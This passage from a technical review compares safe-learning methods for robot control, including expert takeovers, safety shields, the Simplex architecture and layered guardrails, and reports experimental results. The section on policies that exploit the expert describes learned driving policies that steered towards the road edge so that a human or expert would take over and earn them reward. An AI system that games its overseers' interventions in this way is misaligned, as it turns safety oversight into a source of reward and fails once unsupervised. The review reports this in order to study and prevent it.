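EGPO's lead over constrained learning may be partly due to the short training. SAC with a multiplier had 2.21 violations per trial here, but only 0.72 in the HACO experiment, where it trained for a million steps. The two experiments used different sets of roads, so the comparison is rough.

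EGPO had almost no violations during training, but this doesn't include violations from training the expert. Peng and colleagues had trained the expert by constrained reinforcement learning, with very large batches and a long training time, and it probably crashed often in the process. Only a team that already has a safe expert can ignore this earlier training.

A small trial with a human expert on a single map avoided this problem. EGPO had about 6 violations in 15,000 training steps, while SAC with a multiplier had about 450 in 185,000. Tested alone, the EGPO policy succeeded in 90% of trials with 0.12 violations per trial, and the SAC policy succeeded in 94% with 0.06. As with HACO, the human made training much safer, but the resulting policy was not safer.

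### Policies that exploit the expert

A policy that earns reward while an expert protects it can learn to depend on the expert. EGPO therefore sets a budget of 20 expert interventions per episode and enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier, the same way constrained reinforcement learning limits collisions.

When Peng and colleagues removed this budget, the policy learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. During training, the expert then took over and drove well, and the policy received the reward. In tests without the expert, the policy never reached its destination and had one violation in every trial.

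This happens because training credits the policy with everything that follows its action, including the expert's driving. If swerving towards the edge brings in an expert whose driving earns a high reward, swerving itself gets a high value. HACO had the same problem without its takeover cost. The car drove towards the boundary and had a success rate of zero.

The wrong takeover cost can cause the opposite failure. When Li and colleagues assigned a flat cost of 1 to every takeover, the car learned to stay where it started. People react late, so the policy may already be correcting its mistake when they take over. A flat cost then penalizes the correction. The cosine cost is close to zero if the policy's action resembles the person's.

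Policies trained only to copy the expert's actions, as in HG-DAgger, have no incentive to rely on takeovers, because their training objective does not reward what happens after one. That incentive can arise when a team fine-tunes an imitation policy on task success and counts runs that an operator rescued as successes.

### Learning behind a shield

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a least restrictive shield does not stop a learner from finding the best way to do its task in the long run. This addresses the concern that a learner might never find it if a shield keeps overriding its actions.

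Let φ(s, a) be the action that the shield executes when the policy proposes a in state s. The shield leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. The best achievable value behind the shield satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. As a runs through all possible actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. The maximum is therefore the same as if the policy could choose only among safe actions. Because γ is below 1, the equation has a single solution, so the best value behind the shield equals the best value of any policy that is always safe.

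Hsu and colleagues had already made this point about the optimal policy. Oh and colleagues extend it to near-optimal policies and to training. An algorithm that converges in ordinary reinforcement learning also converges with the shield, under the same technical conditions, and every trial during training is safe.

The theorem requires the shield to be least restrictive, every trial to start inside the maximal safe set, and the same shield to stay on after training. A more cautious shield, such as one that never lets the robot dock with a shelf, can lower the best achievable reward. The theorem also does not cover a policy that has only copied demonstrations.

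Oh and colleagues used a simulated two-wheeled car to compare two shields that shared a learned fallback. The car's tasks were to reach a goal among pillars and to drive fast around a circle inside walls. The rollout-based shield was a predictive shield that simulated up to 100 steps ahead and treated a stationary car as safe. The value-based shield used a learned estimate of safety instead of simulation.

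The rollout-based shield had no violations in five training runs on each task. Each run lasted 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The value-based shield allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or plain SAC, which ended an episode after each violation. With either shield, the final policies earned at least as much reward as those of CPO and SAC. The rollout-based shield also made learning faster on the circle task, probably because the car spent less time driving into walls.

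This is strong evidence that a shield need not impair learning, but weaker evidence against constrained learning. The shielded policies used SAC, which learns from old trials as well as new ones, whereas CPO learns only from its latest trials and had smaller networks. SAC with a Lagrange multiplier would have been a fairer comparison. The violation counts also exclude violations during the 2 million steps that trained the shields' fallback. The rollout-based shield could look ahead in the simulator itself, while a real robot would have to rely on an imperfect model.

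### A shield and a policy that learn together

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, compare a learned shield with more kinds of constrained training. Their shield is a neural network that adds a correction to the policy's action. It trains to minimise

‖a_executed − a_policy‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a_executed) + δ).

Here Q predicts the worst harm that will follow the executed action, and δ is a safety margin. Negative values of Q mean that the robot stays safe. The first term keeps corrections small, and the second penalises actions that the network predicts to be unsafe. The weight λ grows during training. If every action is unsafe, the same formula favours the least harmful one, so the robot needs no separate rule for unavoidable accidents. The task policy trains with the shield correcting its actions and receives only the task reward.

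On the simulated car's circle task, FAITH had no violations in testing. Policies with a fixed penalty, a Lagrange multiplier or alternating updates for reward and safety all had some, and so did a barrier-function shield based on a simplified model.

An ablation by Zhang and colleagues is directly relevant to imitation policies. When they trained the task policy without the shield and added the shield afterwards, the average reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe trials fell from 100% to 98.4%. This agrees with the InteR-VLA results, where a shield worked much better with a policy prepared for its corrections. Using a finished shield to train a new task policy worked almost as well as training both together, with an average reward of 18.5 and no violations.

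The researchers then tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to stay out of a space representing a person. Without a shield, it stayed out in 80.4% of 4,096 walking trials. With FAITH, it stayed out in all but two and kept 97% of its reward. With a barrier-function shield tuned to match this safety rate, it kept at most 90%.

In a harder test, the simulation pushed the robot at the start of each trial. FAITH kept it out of the person's space in 85.5% of trials, compared with 84.5% for the best barrier-function shield and 21.5% without a shield. The difference between the two shields could be due to chance. FAITH often let the robot fall away from the person, which counted as safe. The researchers showed this on a real humanoid, with boxes in place of the person, but did not measure a failure rate. They state that the learned shield has no formal guarantee.

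### Taking the shield away after training

Some robots lack the computing power or accurate sensing that a runtime shield needs. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) asked whether a policy can learn from a shield and then work without it. During training, a barrier-function shield corrects each unsafe action. The reward also includes a penalty that grows with how far the policy's proposed action violates the barrier condition and with the size of the correction.

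They tested the policies in 1,000 simulated scenes in which a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls.

| Used in training | Success with the shield on | Success with the shield off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Shield and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When run without the shield, the policy trained with only the shield did worse than one trained with neither. The likely cause is the same as for the takeovers in EGPO. While the shield is on, the policy isn't penalized for steering towards an obstacle, so it doesn't learn to avoid doing so. In both cases, penalizing each intervention largely solves the problem.

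The penalty raised success from 38.7% to 92.7% with the shield off, but made almost no difference with it on (98.8% against 99.0%). A test with every layer working can therefore hide the benefit of a backup.

The shield's lasting effect on the policy was smaller. With the shield off, training with both the shield and the penalty gave 92.7%, and training with the penalty alone gave 91.9%, a difference that could be chance. When random disturbances affected the robot's motion, the gap was larger, with 91.7% for both and 87.6% for the penalty alone. The shield also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

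Yang and colleagues ran their policies without a shield on a real humanoid, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with 30 cm steps. But in the simulated scenes, removing the shield raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7%. That higher rate may be acceptable for a robot that only bumps its foot on a stair, but not for one that could injure someone.

### Simplex: a trusted controller as the expert

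The Simplex architecture combines a handover gate with the kind of check a shield uses. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers first developed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. A monitor switches between a capable controller that nobody has proved safe and a simpler, trusted one. An imitation policy can serve as the capable controller, with the trusted controller as its expert.

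The monitor's decision depends on the trusted controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which that controller is certain to return the robot to stable operation. The imitation policy may control the robot inside the part of this region where the recovery is also safe, but the monitor has to switch to the trusted controller before the robot leaves that part.

For the corridor robot, the trusted controller could be full braking, and the check would be the braking-distance formula. Simplex then works like a shield that replaces unsafe actions, except that the trusted controller keeps control until the robot has recovered. Unlike gates based on novelty or disagreement, this check measures whether the expert can still succeed.

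The region must be small enough to be safe but large enough that the robot doesn't switch too early. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem for a path-following wheeled robot. They describe the robot's state by its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. Before deployment, they compute certified regions for different operating conditions. During use, the monitor assembles the region for the current conditions and can also choose among several trusted controllers to speed up recovery.

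The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. Jäger and colleagues report that the system kept the robot safe when they injected faults and protected a controller trained by behaviour cloning. They tested it in two kinds of simulation and on a physical robot.

They chose to switch between the two controllers rather than blend their commands, because a blend is hard to prove safe. For example, a robot may have room to pass a crate on either side. If the policy steers left and the trusted controller steers right by the same amount, an equal blend drives the robot straight into the crate.

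Simplex needs a reliable measurement of the robot's state, which learned perception may not provide. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* addresses this by pairing a perception monitor with a predictive controller. The controller always keeps a fallback plan that does not depend on learned perception, and switches to it when the monitor raises an alarm. The robot does not have to wait for a human, but if the monitor misses a perception error, the robot still acts on a wrong measurement.

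### Correcting first and taking over second

None of these experiments applies all three limits to one imitation policy. The closest is Chen and Nan's master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (2026), whose system combines correction and takeover but includes no policy trained with a safety cost.

The system works with a finished policy without retraining it. A learned network, the critic, estimates the risk of a collision and how strongly the robot is heading for danger. If a proposed action moves the robot towards the nearest obstacle, the system searches for a similar action with a lower estimated risk when the risk is moderate, and switches to a learned recovery policy when the risk is high and the robot is very close.

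Chen and Nan tested each layer on policies trained by behaviour cloning, in two simulated mazes and on a simulated arm that had to move an object past a wall.

| Share of trials with a collision | Medium maze | Large maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 62% | 63% | 94% |
| Correction only | 46% | 46% | Not reported |
| Takeover only | 42% | 51% | 28% |
| Both | 31% | 40% | 13% |

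Using both layers together gave the best results in every setting. On the arm, the safe success rate rose from 6% to 82%. Corrections also reduced average takeover steps per trial from 12.6 to 10.8, because the arm got into serious danger less often. The arm results come from a single training run, so another run might give different figures.

The timing of the takeover greatly affected the results. For comparison, the researchers tested Recovery RL, an earlier method that hands over completely when its estimated risk crosses a threshold. At its original threshold, it collided in only 6% of the arm trials but never finished the task, while at a higher threshold it finished the task in 92% of trials but collided in 97%.

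### When layers fail together

Two layers are most useful if they fail in different situations. In the medium maze, correction alone reduced the collision rate to 74% of its original value, and takeover alone reduced it to 67%. If their effects were independent, using both would roughly halve the original rate, to 31%, which is what Chen and Nan measured. In the large maze, the same calculation gives 37%, and they measured 40%.

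These results are encouraging, but the tests could not reveal some of the most important ways both layers could fail together. Both layers used the same critic and received exact distances from the simulator. On a real robot, if the camera missed an obstacle, both would receive wrong information.

A shared cause of failure can remove most of the benefit of a second safety layer. Suppose a gate and a shield each miss 10% of dangerous situations. If their failures are independent, 1% of dangerous situations are missed by both. If a camera error makes both miss 5% of dangerous situations, and their other failures are independent, about 5.3% are missed by both. Improving either layer's algorithm could not bring this below 5%.

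In one of Chen and Nan's tests, the simulation overrode the robot's commands for five steps and pushed it towards danger. The two layers reduced the collision rate only from 78% to 66%, since neither could act until the push ended. A failed brake would have a similar effect, however many layers sent a stop command.

Nesti and colleagues run the neural network under Linux and put the monitor, the trusted controller and the basic sensing and motor functions in an isolated part of the computer with predictable timing. If the network crashes, responds late or comes under a cyberattack, the trusted controller can still act. They tested this design on a pendulum and a small rover. The network and the trusted controller run on the same chip, so a hardware fault could still disable both.

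For the corridor robot, a laser-based braking shield would complement a camera-based policy better than a second camera-based monitor would. The laser might miss a glass door, but it could detect the crate even if the policy's image encoding did not represent it.

Layers can also weaken each other if they keep learning. When an intervention prevents a collision, the critic is trained on a dangerous situation that ended safely. Chen and Nan warn that the critic may gradually learn to underestimate the danger and then intervene too late. They suggest estimating what would have happened if the robot had carried out the policy's original action.
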